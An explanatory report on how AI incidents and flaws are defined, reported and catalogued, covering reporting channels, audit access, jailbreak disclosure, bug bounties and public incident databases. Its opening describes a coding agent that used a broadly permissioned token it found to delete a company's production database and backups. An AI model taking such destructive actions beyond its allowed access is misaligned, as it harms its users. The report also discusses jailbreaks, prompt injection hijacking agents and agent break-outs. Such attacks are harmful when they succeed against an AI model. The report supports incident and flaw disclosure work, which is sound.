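# Scattered AI Incident Reporting and the Limits of Outside Verification

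## What counts as an AI incident and who can see inside a model

AI incident reporting means recording events in which an artificial intelligence system caused harm, or nearly did, so that people can fix the fault and prevent it from recurring. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have had similar reporting systems for decades, but there is no single place to report AI incidents. Someone who notices a failure may write to the company behind the system, a public database, a regulator or a newspaper, and hardly any of these recipients can examine the system themselves.

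On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. According to *Incident 1469* in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, the agent was working in a staging environment (a practice copy of the service) when it used an access token with broad permissions to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. This also deleted the volume's backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, which drew on an X post by PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, reported that the outage lasted 30 hours.

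Railway needed to know about such an event because it could close the gap that allowed it. Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog that the agent had found a long-lived token on disk and used it on an older interface, where a delete command took effect immediately and permanently. In Railway's dashboard, the same command took effect only after 48 hours, which gave users time to cancel it. Railway nevertheless recovered the data, and it extended the delay to the older interface. Anthropic and the makers of Cursor also had reason to know, since other customers could run the same model in the same tool. The event became public because Crane decided to post about it.

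Checking the account is harder. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs its own incident monitor, which has an entry dated three days later. That entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), gives the cause as a misinterpreted routine task and includes lost reservations and customer records in the damage. Abdelwahab reports that the customer has all its data back. The entry may predate the recovery, because a language model writes each summary from news articles when the event enters the monitor, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. But "misinterpreted" is a claim about what happened inside the agent, and readers of the news could not test it. PC Gamer's headline quoted the agent's statement, "I violated every principle I was given",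 but a model's remarks about its past conduct are further output and weak evidence of what produced that conduct.

### Incident, near miss, hazard and flaw

Harm occurred at PocketOS, so both archives call it an incident. They classify near misses differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the OECD's definitions. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm, and the paper counts near misses as hazards.

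The AI Incident Database also counts near harms as incidents, and its editors can open a record based on an allegation in a public source. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out these rules. The AI system must have mattered to the outcome, so editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without it. They put risks without an event in a separate category, called "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) traces that category to a backlog of submissions that did not meet the criteria for an incident.

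| | OECD | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Harm happened | AI incident | AI incident, even if the harm is only alleged |
| Harm nearly happened | AI hazard | AI incident, if something outside the system prevented the harm |
| A weakness exists, but no event has followed | AI hazard, if it could plausibly lead to an incident | AI issue |
| Harms that count | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property (money included), communities or the environment | Harm to people, property or the environment, which editors read to include reputation, civil liberties and public institutions |

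Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, arrange these concepts in a sequence. It starts with a flaw, a property of the system that makes unwanted behaviour possible. When the system interacts with the outside world, the flaw creates a situation in which something can go wrong. The result is either a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, or a harm event. Wei and Heim also call the initial condition a "hazard", before anything has happened, whereas an OECD hazard can be an event that has already ended without harm. Because "hazard" has both meanings, "flaw" is the safer word for a property of the system.

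Suppose a clinic's AI assistant drafts a prescription for 50 milligrams when the doctor dictated 5.0, and the doctor signs it. The pharmacist questions the dose and calls, and the patient gets the right tablets. Under the OECD definition, this is a hazard. The AI Incident Database counts it as an incident because a person outside the system interrupted a chain of events that could easily have ended in harm. A third archive, the AIAAIC Repository, also accepts potential harm, but its definition, as quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), covers only events that become public, so the prescription counts there only if the error becomes public. The error falls outside the legal categories because a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act requires harm that has occurred, and California's "critical safety incident" concerns catastrophic risk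 and loss of control in the most capable models.

Small changes to the event would change how it is classified. If the assistant's own dose checker had blocked the prescription, the database's editors would usually reject the report, because a built-in safeguard had worked. If the pharmacist had worked inside the clinic and routinely reviewed every draft, the editors would find the decision harder, because Atherton and McGregor allow that human operators and workflows can be part of an AI system. If the patient had taken the tablets and fallen ill, both archives would count an incident. And if a researcher had noticed in a test that the assistant drops decimal points, with no patient involved, the finding would be a flaw, which the database files as an issue and the OECD as a hazard. A researcher who adds up "incidents" from the two archives is therefore combining events that meet different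 definitions.

### Where a report can go

The patient, the doctor and the assistant's supplier would not all have the same channels open to them.

| Channel | Who may report | Who reads the report | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company feedback button | Any user | The company's staff or its software | No |
| Bug-bounty programme (a company pays outsiders who find flaws) | Researchers who accept the programme's rules | The company, often with a contractor that runs the platform | Seldom, and usually only with the company's consent |
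| Public database | Anyone, at the AI Incident Database; the OECD monitor draws on news alone | Human editors at the database; language models at the OECD | Yes |
| State agency | Developers of the most capable models, under a legal duty; in California, members of the public too | Agency staff | The agency has no duty to publish individual reports |
| EU AI Office | Companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models, under a legal duty | The Office's staff | The Office has no duty to publish |
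| US federal agencies | AI developers, through a process that officials began designing in October 2026 | Federal officials | If the company or the government chooses |
| Courts | Anyone with grounds to sue | The judge, the opposing side, sometimes a jury | Mostly, though a judge can seal evidence |
| Press | Anyone | Journalists | Yes, if an outlet runs the story |

Legal duties to report AI incidents are narrow. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that EU reports on "high-risk" systems go to national authorities, and that nobody has a mandate to combine them with the reports that go to the AI Office. They add that the great majority of AI deployments worldwide fall under no incident reporting scheme. The US federal channel is the newest. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building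 Block of AI Governance*, a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and only afterwards put an official in charge of working out how.

The parties with the most evidence about an AI incident tend to publicize it least. A developer holds the logs but reports to officials who need not publish, while a patient can reach a newspaper or a database but has no logs. Lawsuits are a partial exception because a court can order a company to hand over documents, though slowly and for one case at a time. Otherwise, companies decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script*. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, supports this observation. Although several jurisdictions already had reporting duties in force, the public learned of that year's break-outs by AI agents from independent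 researchers, government evaluators, the AI firms and the companies that the agents had breached.

Some systems lack even the first channel in the table. A model run on someone's own computer may have no feedback button, and its developer may never see a log. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent reporting on open models and agents.

### Two meanings of "black box"

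People call AI models black boxes for two reasons. First, models are opaque. A large model produces answers using billions of numbers, called weights, set during training. Nobody, including the developer, can fully trace how these weights turn a question into an answer. Second, many models are closed, meaning the developer lets outsiders send questions and read answers but shows them nothing else.

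A model can be opaque without being closed. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, but its computations are still hard to follow. A company can also hand over the logs of a closed system without making the model any less opaque. The distinction matters because logs can answer many questions about an incident, such as which token an agent used or what text reached a clinic's assistant on a given morning. Explaining why a model dropped a decimal point requires understanding its computations, which may not be possible even with full access.

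Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify access by what an outsider can see. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. That is enough to establish that a system behaves in a certain way. For example, an investigator could give the clinic's assistant the same dictation a hundred times and count the errors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because the evidence comes from the specific system under examination. That reasoning is sound, but black-box testing has limits. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers to those questions without fixing the fault. There are also far too many possible inputs to test them all.

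White-box access opens the model itself. The auditor sees the weights and the internal computations, and can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Such access can establish that a model has an ability it does not show. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still hold the dangerous knowledge, and fine-tuning can bring it out. At the clinic, an auditor could use the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would shift the output, to search for the dictations most likely to cause the error. A black-box tester has to guess at them. (Grey-box access lies in between, and gives a few internal figures, such as the probability of each possible next word.)

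Contextual access covers what surrounds the model: logs, training data, source code, internal test results, and staff. Casper and colleagues call most of this "outside-the-box" access. An auditor can use it to establish where a fault came from and what the company knew. The auditor could not learn from the weights, for example, that an internal test had found the decimal error months earlier and that someone had filed the result away. Contextual access is separate from white-box access rather than a higher grade of it, since an auditor can have the weights without the training data, or the documents without any way to query the model. An auditor reconstructing a single event will often learn more from the logs alone than from the weights alone.

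Outsiders mostly get black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that companies often restrict the evaluators they invite to black-box access, with limited information and days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that deeper access usually comes through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A patient with a wrong prescription starts with much less access than these invited experts.

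Companies have real reasons for keeping models closed. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities alone can let a rival work out a model's size and architecture, and that an evaluator who studies the safety filters learns how to get around them. They expect that controlled interfaces, non-disclosure agreements and on-site reading rooms can contain most of the risk. Brundage and colleagues also accept that many details should stay confidential, but point out that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and prospective buyers under contract.

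### Why scattered reports and closed models make each other worse

Incident reporting can work well with many channels. Wei and Heim cite the reporting of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States, where the aviation regulator receives reports from a central system and at least ten others. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of all reports and added information to another 7 percent that also came from other sources. One study estimated that 91 percent of collisions were reaching the regulator. Scattered reports can be combined like this when someone can tell that two of them describe the same collision or the same kind of collision.

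Editors of AI incident archives often cannot tell whether two reports share a cause. Atherton and McGregor let editors file an event as a "variant" of an earlier one only if the system is the same and the causes and harms are substantially similar. If the system is unknown, they advise a looser link. Suppose two clinics using different dictation products each report a tenfold dose error. Both products may run on the same underlying model, and the error may lie in that model or in the dictation software. The suppliers can find out, but the editor cannot, so the archive may record one flaw as two separate incidents.

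Scattered reporting also makes it harder to get access to a model, because a single anecdote is weak grounds for demanding logs or weights. The supplier can reply that the doctor misspoke, or that an update has fixed the problem, and no outsider can check whether that is true. Several matching reports would make the demand much harder to refuse, but they may be spread across a feedback inbox, a sealed court file and a local newspaper, with nobody reading all of them.

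Even a complete archive would leave the most useful question open, which is whether a system is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count of incidents mixes three quantities. In the simplest form,

$$N = E \times h \times r$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded incidents, $E$ is how much people use the system, $h$ is the rate of harm per use, and $r$ is the share of harms that somebody reports. If $N$ doubles in a year, the system may have become twice as harmful, or twice as many people may be using it, or journalists may have taken twice the interest. Usage figures would separate $E$ from $h$, but for most kinds of AI harm, Mengesha and colleagues find, such figures either do not exist or are not public. The reporting share $r$ differs from channel to channel as well, so pooling the channels does not cancel it out.

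## Reporting one flaw to many AI companies

Outsiders who find a flaw in an AI model often report it to a single company, even when other companies' models share it. Suppose a university researcher discovers a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer questions its safeguards should block, and it works on chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and a smaller developer. The editor of an incident archive often cannot tell whether two reports describe the same fault. This researcher has good reason to think that hers do, because she typed the same prompt into all five chatbots, but each company will see only the evidence from its own chatbot.

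### Finding a form and reading the scope

Her first problem is knowing where to send the report. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI companies, public databases and security organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about the existing channels, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report. The forms range from 7 fields for OpenAI's security bounty to 53 at MITRE, a US non-profit that tracks attacks on AI systems. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Most systems have no standard field for the model's version or how the user accessed it, so staff may struggle to find what failed. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one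 flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

She also has to work out which companies want the report. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI handles some of them through private programmes. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward in one of these to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide range of questions) that defeats its biosafety challenge. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* has a similar limit and pays up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks that draw out detailed information on biological threats. Researchers must apply to join OpenAI's biosafety programme or Anthropic's programme, but Anthropic also has an open form for the same kind of finding, described in its *Public Vulnerability Reporting*.

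Google (2023) excluded jailbreaks that affect only the user's own session from its bounties and pointed researchers to a separate channel for content problems. The dedicated AI bounty it launched in October 2025 also excluded jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. SecurityWeek also lists prompt injections (text that inserts an attacker's instructions into a model's input) as out of scope, but Longpre and colleagues count three of Google's four categories of prompt attack as in scope, so a researcher could easily be unsure which attacks qualify.

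Microsoft gives more guidance. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reviewed the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that Microsoft publishes a severity table for AI flaws and had revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor. The smaller developer probably has some channel for reporting flaws, since only 8 percent of the model providers in the study had none.

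The same technique can therefore earn a large reward or nothing, depending on what it gets a model to produce. A researcher may qualify for a reward at OpenAI and Anthropic if it produces detailed answers about biological weapons, but probably at neither if it only produces advice on defrauding pensioners.

### Legal risk

Testing a model may break the company's rules. Cohen and Sherrets warn in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that broad readings of terms of service deter researchers, because the terms often prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. Even without a lawsuit, a ban can be a serious penalty for someone whose work depends on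 access to the model.

The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, CyberScoop reports. But a test for bias or harmful advice may not count as security research, and the policy does not stop a company from closing an account. Companies can offer further protection through a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against researchers who follow the rules. (This differs from the safe harbours in some incident laws, which cover companies that report on themselves.) Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67 percent of the policies that mention AI flaws and in 18 percent of those that do not. Each promise covers only the company that made it, so the researcher needs one from each of the five companies.

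Joining a bounty programme can create a new legal risk. Anthropic's programme requires a non-disclosure agreement that bars participants from disclosing any jailbreak outside the programme without the company's express consent, even after Anthropic has resolved it. Read literally, this would stop the researcher from warning the other four companies without that consent. Anthropic has a reason for the rule, since a published jailbreak for biological threats could help someone misuse other models too. But the rule has no general exception for telling those models' developers, who are best placed to prevent that misuse. OpenAI's biology programme also requires a non-disclosure agreement.

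### Five replies and five ticket numbers

Piao and colleagues found that 65 percent of vendor policies that mention AI commit to a response time, compared with 31 percent of the others. Some vendors promise an answer within 90 days, and others only "as soon as possible". Piao and colleagues also cite an earlier team that reported one flaw to several makers of commercial language models and received little response. Most of the makers did not release fixes at the time.

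In software security, a flaw can receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public number that vendors, databases and security teams all use for the same problem. The five AI companies would normally each assign their own ticket number. OpenAI may move a report between its safety and security programmes, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. If OpenAI closes its ticket and agrees to publication, the researcher has to remember that the other four tickets are still open. Google and the CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that coordinates the repair of software flaws, run the only two of the 12 systems that ask reporters whether the flaw is already public or soon will be.

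This burden tempts researchers to take shortcuts. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), someone who finds a flaw usually either emails the developer privately and never hears of it again, or posts it on social media to shame the company. Posting reaches all five companies at once, but also anyone who wants to misuse the models.

### What 264 vendors accept

The researcher's difficulties are typical of the industry. Piao and colleagues took their 264 companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. They searched for each company's disclosure policy in standard security files, on bug-bounty platforms and through search engines, and collected 168 documents. Forty-eight vendors mentioned AI flaws. The team split the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two team members independently labelled the same 100 passages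 and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team also traced 205 AI-related changes up to August 2025 using archived versions of the policies.

Only 46 vendors (17 percent) explained how to report AI flaws. Nine of them invited such reports and gave guidance, 29 added AI to their existing rules, and eight sent AI problems to a separate channel that paid nothing. Another 115 vendors (44 percent) had some way to report security flaws but did not mention AI. The remaining 103 (39 percent) were closed to AI reports, nearly all because they had no reporting channel, while seven explicitly excluded AI.

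A vendor may fix AI flaws even if its policy does not mention them. The company behind Cursor, the programming tool in the PocketOS case, had such a policy but had patched some AI flaws. Piao and colleagues also could not see private programmes or internal testing, so their figures reflect what vendors tell outsiders to expect. Some vendors will do better in practice.

Policies that did mention AI were much more welcoming to some flaws than to others:

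| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly accept reports of flaws that threaten customer data or their own intellectual property. They tend to exclude flaws in the content their models generate, commonly explaining that the model is behaving as expected or that the flaw has no measurable effect on security.

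Companies have changed their rules quickly. The first change that Piao and colleagues found was an exclusion, which the travel site Tripadvisor added in 2018. Seven companies made AI-related changes in 2023 and at least 20 in 2024. Most changes concerned scope, and additions outnumbered exclusions by about two to one. Some came long after the underlying research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the sample expressly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Vendors responded faster to jailbreaks and prompt injection, which users discussed widely once ChatGPT appeared.

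To see whether the policies matched actual harms, the team compared them with 320 entries in the AI Incident Database involving the same vendors, and with 359 papers from four security conferences. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the incidents, but only 5 percent of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The papers, like the policies, concentrated on technical attacks. The comparison probably overstates the mismatch, because journalists notice an offensive chatbot more readily than a data leak that a company quietly repairs. Even so, news coverage alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

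### Where the software model fits

Piao and colleagues set out two views of AI flaws. The first is that AI needs no special rules, so if a flaw leaks customers' data, the vendor should pay for the report whether the flaw is in a database or a language model. This view works well for the top rows of the table. The second is that some AI flaws differ enough from software bugs to need new procedures, and the researcher's jailbreak is a good example.

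A jailbreak may work on some attempts and fail on others because a language model's output is partly random, whereas a software bug usually occurs every time someone repeats the same steps. OpenAI's safety bounty therefore requires an attack on an agent to succeed at least half the time. This threshold gives staff attacks they can reproduce, but it also excludes flaws that matter. If hidden text on a web page hijacks one agent in ten, and a thousand agents read the page, the attacker can expect about a hundred successes.

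Measuring the success rate takes many attempts. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, three successes in ten tries are compatible with a true rate of about 10 to 60 percent, so the company could not tell whether the flaw meets OpenAI's threshold. Thirty successes in a hundred tries narrow the range to about 22 to 40 percent. Researchers would normally automate a test of that size, but terms of service often prohibit automated collection, so gathering better evidence can expose them to more legal risk.

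AI flaws also transfer between models. A software flaw can similarly affect many products that contain the same faulty component, and the security field has procedures for such cases. But a software vendor can check whether its product contains the component, while the five AI companies in the example may share no code, and each would have to test the prompt on its own model. The recipients also include companies that build products on these models, and the public often does not know which model a product uses.

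Bias raises a different difficulty because it involves no break-in. A model that gives worse career advice to women is working as built, and the bias shows only across many answers. The security teams that read bug reports look for a crossed boundary, such as one customer seeing another's files. Google made a similar argument for excluding jailbreaks, saying they affect only the user's own session. That is reasonable when only the user can be harmed, but a user who obtains instructions for a weapon can harm other people.

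Finally, a company may not be able to fix the flaw completely. OpenAI's policy at the time of the Piao study described model safety problems as "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Google thought that fully preventing jailbreaks might be infeasible. A company can retrain the model or add a filter, but the change may block the researcher's exact prompt and miss a reworded one. This complicates coordinated disclosure, in which researchers give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish. If a fix only makes the attack less likely to work, someone has to decide how low its success rate must be for the flaw to count as fixed.

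### A standard report

In March 2025, 34 researchers, lawyers and security specialists proposed adapting the software system to these differences. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, recommended a standard flaw report, legal protection for researchers, and disclosure programmes that could coordinate reports of flaws affecting many systems. Its co-authors came from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties.

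In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel describe what the standard report contains. It identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policies the behaviour violates, and includes tags that help staff decide what to fix first. For flaws in a model's output, they also recommend statistics on how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. The researcher could state that her prompt worked in 30 of 100 attempts on one model and 80 of 100 on another, so the second company would know to act quickly.

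FLARE-AI, a website that Longpre and several colleagues released in July 2026, puts the standard report into practice. A reporter first says whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the site refuses the report and points the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. The full form has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. The site turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read, suggests recipients, and gives the report an identifier that all the companies that receive it could use.

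People who find flaws cannot yet rely on the FLARE-AI site to reach many companies. At its launch, Zhu and colleagues described it as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. The FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the published evidence covers only the design and trials with security researchers. The site's effect on the number of reports and the speed of repairs remains untested.

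Easier reporting could also overwhelm the people who read the reports. If 20 researchers find the same jailbreak and each reports it to five companies instead of one, the companies receive 100 reports instead of 20. Security researchers consulted on FLARE-AI warned that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and they suggested software that groups reports by meaning. AI adds to the number of reports by helping people find flaws and write them up. OpenAI expects a rise in AI-found software flaws and has drawn up a five-stage plan for handling them, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026). A shared identifier would help because staff could attach later reports to the first one, but it would not give a small developer enough people to test the reports.

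### Protection and payment

The second proposal asks companies to promise not to take legal action against a researcher unless there is evidence that she broke their testing rules. Those rules would require good faith, which includes protecting privacy and not harming real users. Longpre and Appel also want reporting systems that, unlike a plain email address, let researchers stay anonymous and still talk with the company while it reproduces and fixes the flaw.

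This proposal made some progress in January 2026, when HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, standard terms that companies can use to authorise AI testing. CyberScoop reports that the terms cover AI safety and unintended behaviour, areas that older promises for security research often left unclear. Shared terms save a researcher from interpreting five differently worded promises, but they protect her only at companies that have adopted them.

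Longpre and Appel also proposed "flaw bounties", which would pay for reports of safety and trustworthiness problems as well as security flaws. OpenAI now does this in part. In 2025 Piao and colleagues listed it among the vendors that sent AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel, but its 2026 safety bounty pays for several of these problems. For flaws outside its list, OpenAI considers a reward only if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition again requires a clean patch, which will be hard to provide for biased answers and most jailbreaks. In November 2026 the company raised the top reward in its main bug bounty, which covers security flaws, to $172,000 (Pogorelec 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

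Anthropic opened its bug bounty to the public in May 2026 (Blockchain.News, *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne*), but its jailbreak programme still requires researchers to apply and covers only biological threats. Google's October 2025 rules moved away from the proposal by excluding jailbreaks and "alignment issues" from rewards, though the company encouraged researchers to report them anyway. Microsoft was already among the nine most welcoming vendors in the Piao study.

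### A hub to route reports

The most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. The researcher would send it one report, and its staff would forward it to every affected developer, the sites that host or distribute the models, the makers of products built on them, and government agencies. The public would see the report after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the delay and handle companies' requests for more time, so the researcher wouldn't have to negotiate five separate dates.

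No one had built a complete system for this by late 2026, but the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can do part of the work. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to the center's platform for software flaws. The center's experts review a report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE identifiers. This comes closest to handling the researcher's jailbreak, although a CVE suits a hijacked agent better than a pattern of biased advice.

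A hub would also be an attractive target for thieves, because it would hold working attacks on many companies' models, including some that had not been fixed. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by not storing reports centrally. It is designed to give developers the full technical details but send public databases only what is fit to publish. A center that manages deadlines cannot avoid storage as easily, because its staff have to keep each report until the last company has responded. This risk has to be weighed against current practice, in which the same details sit in five company inboxes and sometimes on social media.

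Companies may also resist the hub because they want to decide which reports they handle first. Anthropic awards its jailbreak bounties at its "sole criteria and discretion", and OpenAI decides case by case on flaws outside its list. A company that has to fund the repairs has a fair claim to choose their order, but it also has a commercial reason to keep a flaw from its competitors, even when their models probably share it. OpenAI's plan for AI-found software flaws, as Zorz describes it, lets a program's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. That rule is workable when a program has one set of maintainers, but if a jailbreak works on five companies' models, the first company to receive the report could keep the other four waiting.

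## Public databases of AI incidents

Companies can keep the flaw reports they receive private, but they don't decide what enters public incident databases. Four of the main databases are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AIAAIC Repository and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. All four use public information, mostly news, but turn it into entries in different ways.

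### How each database builds its list

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. By spring 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors had sent it 4,932 submissions, and anonymous contributors had sent another 934. Most submissions are news articles that contributors happened to read. Besides applying the tests of causation and harm, an editor checks that the article describes a specific event and an identifiable AI system, and that at least one source supports the essentials. An allegation is enough for inclusion under the rules that Atherton and McGregor set out, so many of the database's titles contain the word "reportedly".

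Editors treat each article as a "report" and attach it to an "incident", the event itself. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey where a machine punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline reported that 54 workers were treated and another that 24 were in hospital, but both articles belong to one incident. Editors make these links by hand, and Russo and colleagues built software that suggests likely matches. The database held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026, and its numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026).

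The OECD monitor uses language models to select incidents from the news. A news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". The monitor takes the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. According to the OECD, a small OpenAI model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event takes the most common label among its articles. To avoid duplicates, software finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and another model checks whether the new one belongs with any of them. In spring 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD does not verify the articles. It plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and direct submissions in a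 common format.

The AIAAIC Repository has a wider scope. AIAAIC describes it as an independent, public-interest record of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, so a public dispute over a simple scoring formula could qualify. Like the AI Incident Database, it accepts submissions from the public. Users can filter entries by criteria including location, industry and technology. According to an old description quoted in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, the repository had more than 1,000 entries. It is probably larger now.

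The MIT tracker takes all its reports from the AI Incident Database. A language-model system built by the company Arcola AI labels them by risk, cause, harm and severity. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* reports a total of 1,600 incidents. Any event missing from the database is also missing from the tracker, so a researcher who finds the same trend in both has not independently confirmed it.

### From news story to entry

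These rules can turn one story into one entry, several or none:

| News story | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi blocks an ambulance, and a regulator opens an inquiry six weeks later | One incident with two reports | Probably two incidents |
| An article describes a deepfake campaign and documents one victim's case in detail | One incident, or one for the campaign and one for the victim | Usually one incident |
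| A feature discusses AI scams in general, without a specific case | No incident (possibly an issue) | Sometimes an incident |
| A chatbot is offline for an afternoon, with no serious consequences | None | Probably none |

The OECD monitor counts the robotaxi story as two events because it gathers articles about an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. News about an incident often continues for months or years, through lawsuits and official findings, so the limit probably inflates the monitor's counts substantially.

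Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the team removed duplicates and general stories. The AI Incident Database returned 12 matches, of which six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were general stories.

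Entries also differ in how much harm they cover. The team's software estimated that the 12 matches in the AI Incident Database covered about 10,000 to 110,000 instances of harm, nearly all from two of the general stories.

### Classifying by cause and by harm

Editors or software can label each event in a database in several ways. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the database as a platform for classifying incidents for different operational and research purposes. The database therefore hosts several classification schemes, which its *List of taxonomies* sets out.

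Two of the schemes concern causes. Goals, Methods and Failures records the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical failure, and marks each as "known" or "potential". MIT's causal scheme records whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether the event was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment.

Two other classification schemes concern harm. The one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. MIT's domain scheme sorts cases into seven domains and 24 subdomains, including one for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

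Each scheme could classify the deletion of PocketOS's database. Under Goals, Methods and Failures, it involved a coding assistant that ran on a language model, with a technical failure that outsiders could mark only as "potential". In MIT's causal scheme, it was probably an unintentional act by an AI after deployment. CSET would count the lost data and business as tangible harm. The labels serve different users, such as an engineer looking for similar faults or an insurer adding up losses.

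Sidhu and colleagues argue that several classification schemes can usefully coexist, but that inconsistent definitions across jurisdictions create friction, because a legal definition determines who must report what. Definitions also matter for research because they determine which events enter a database. Researchers can add new labels to existing entries, but not to a near miss that the editors left out.

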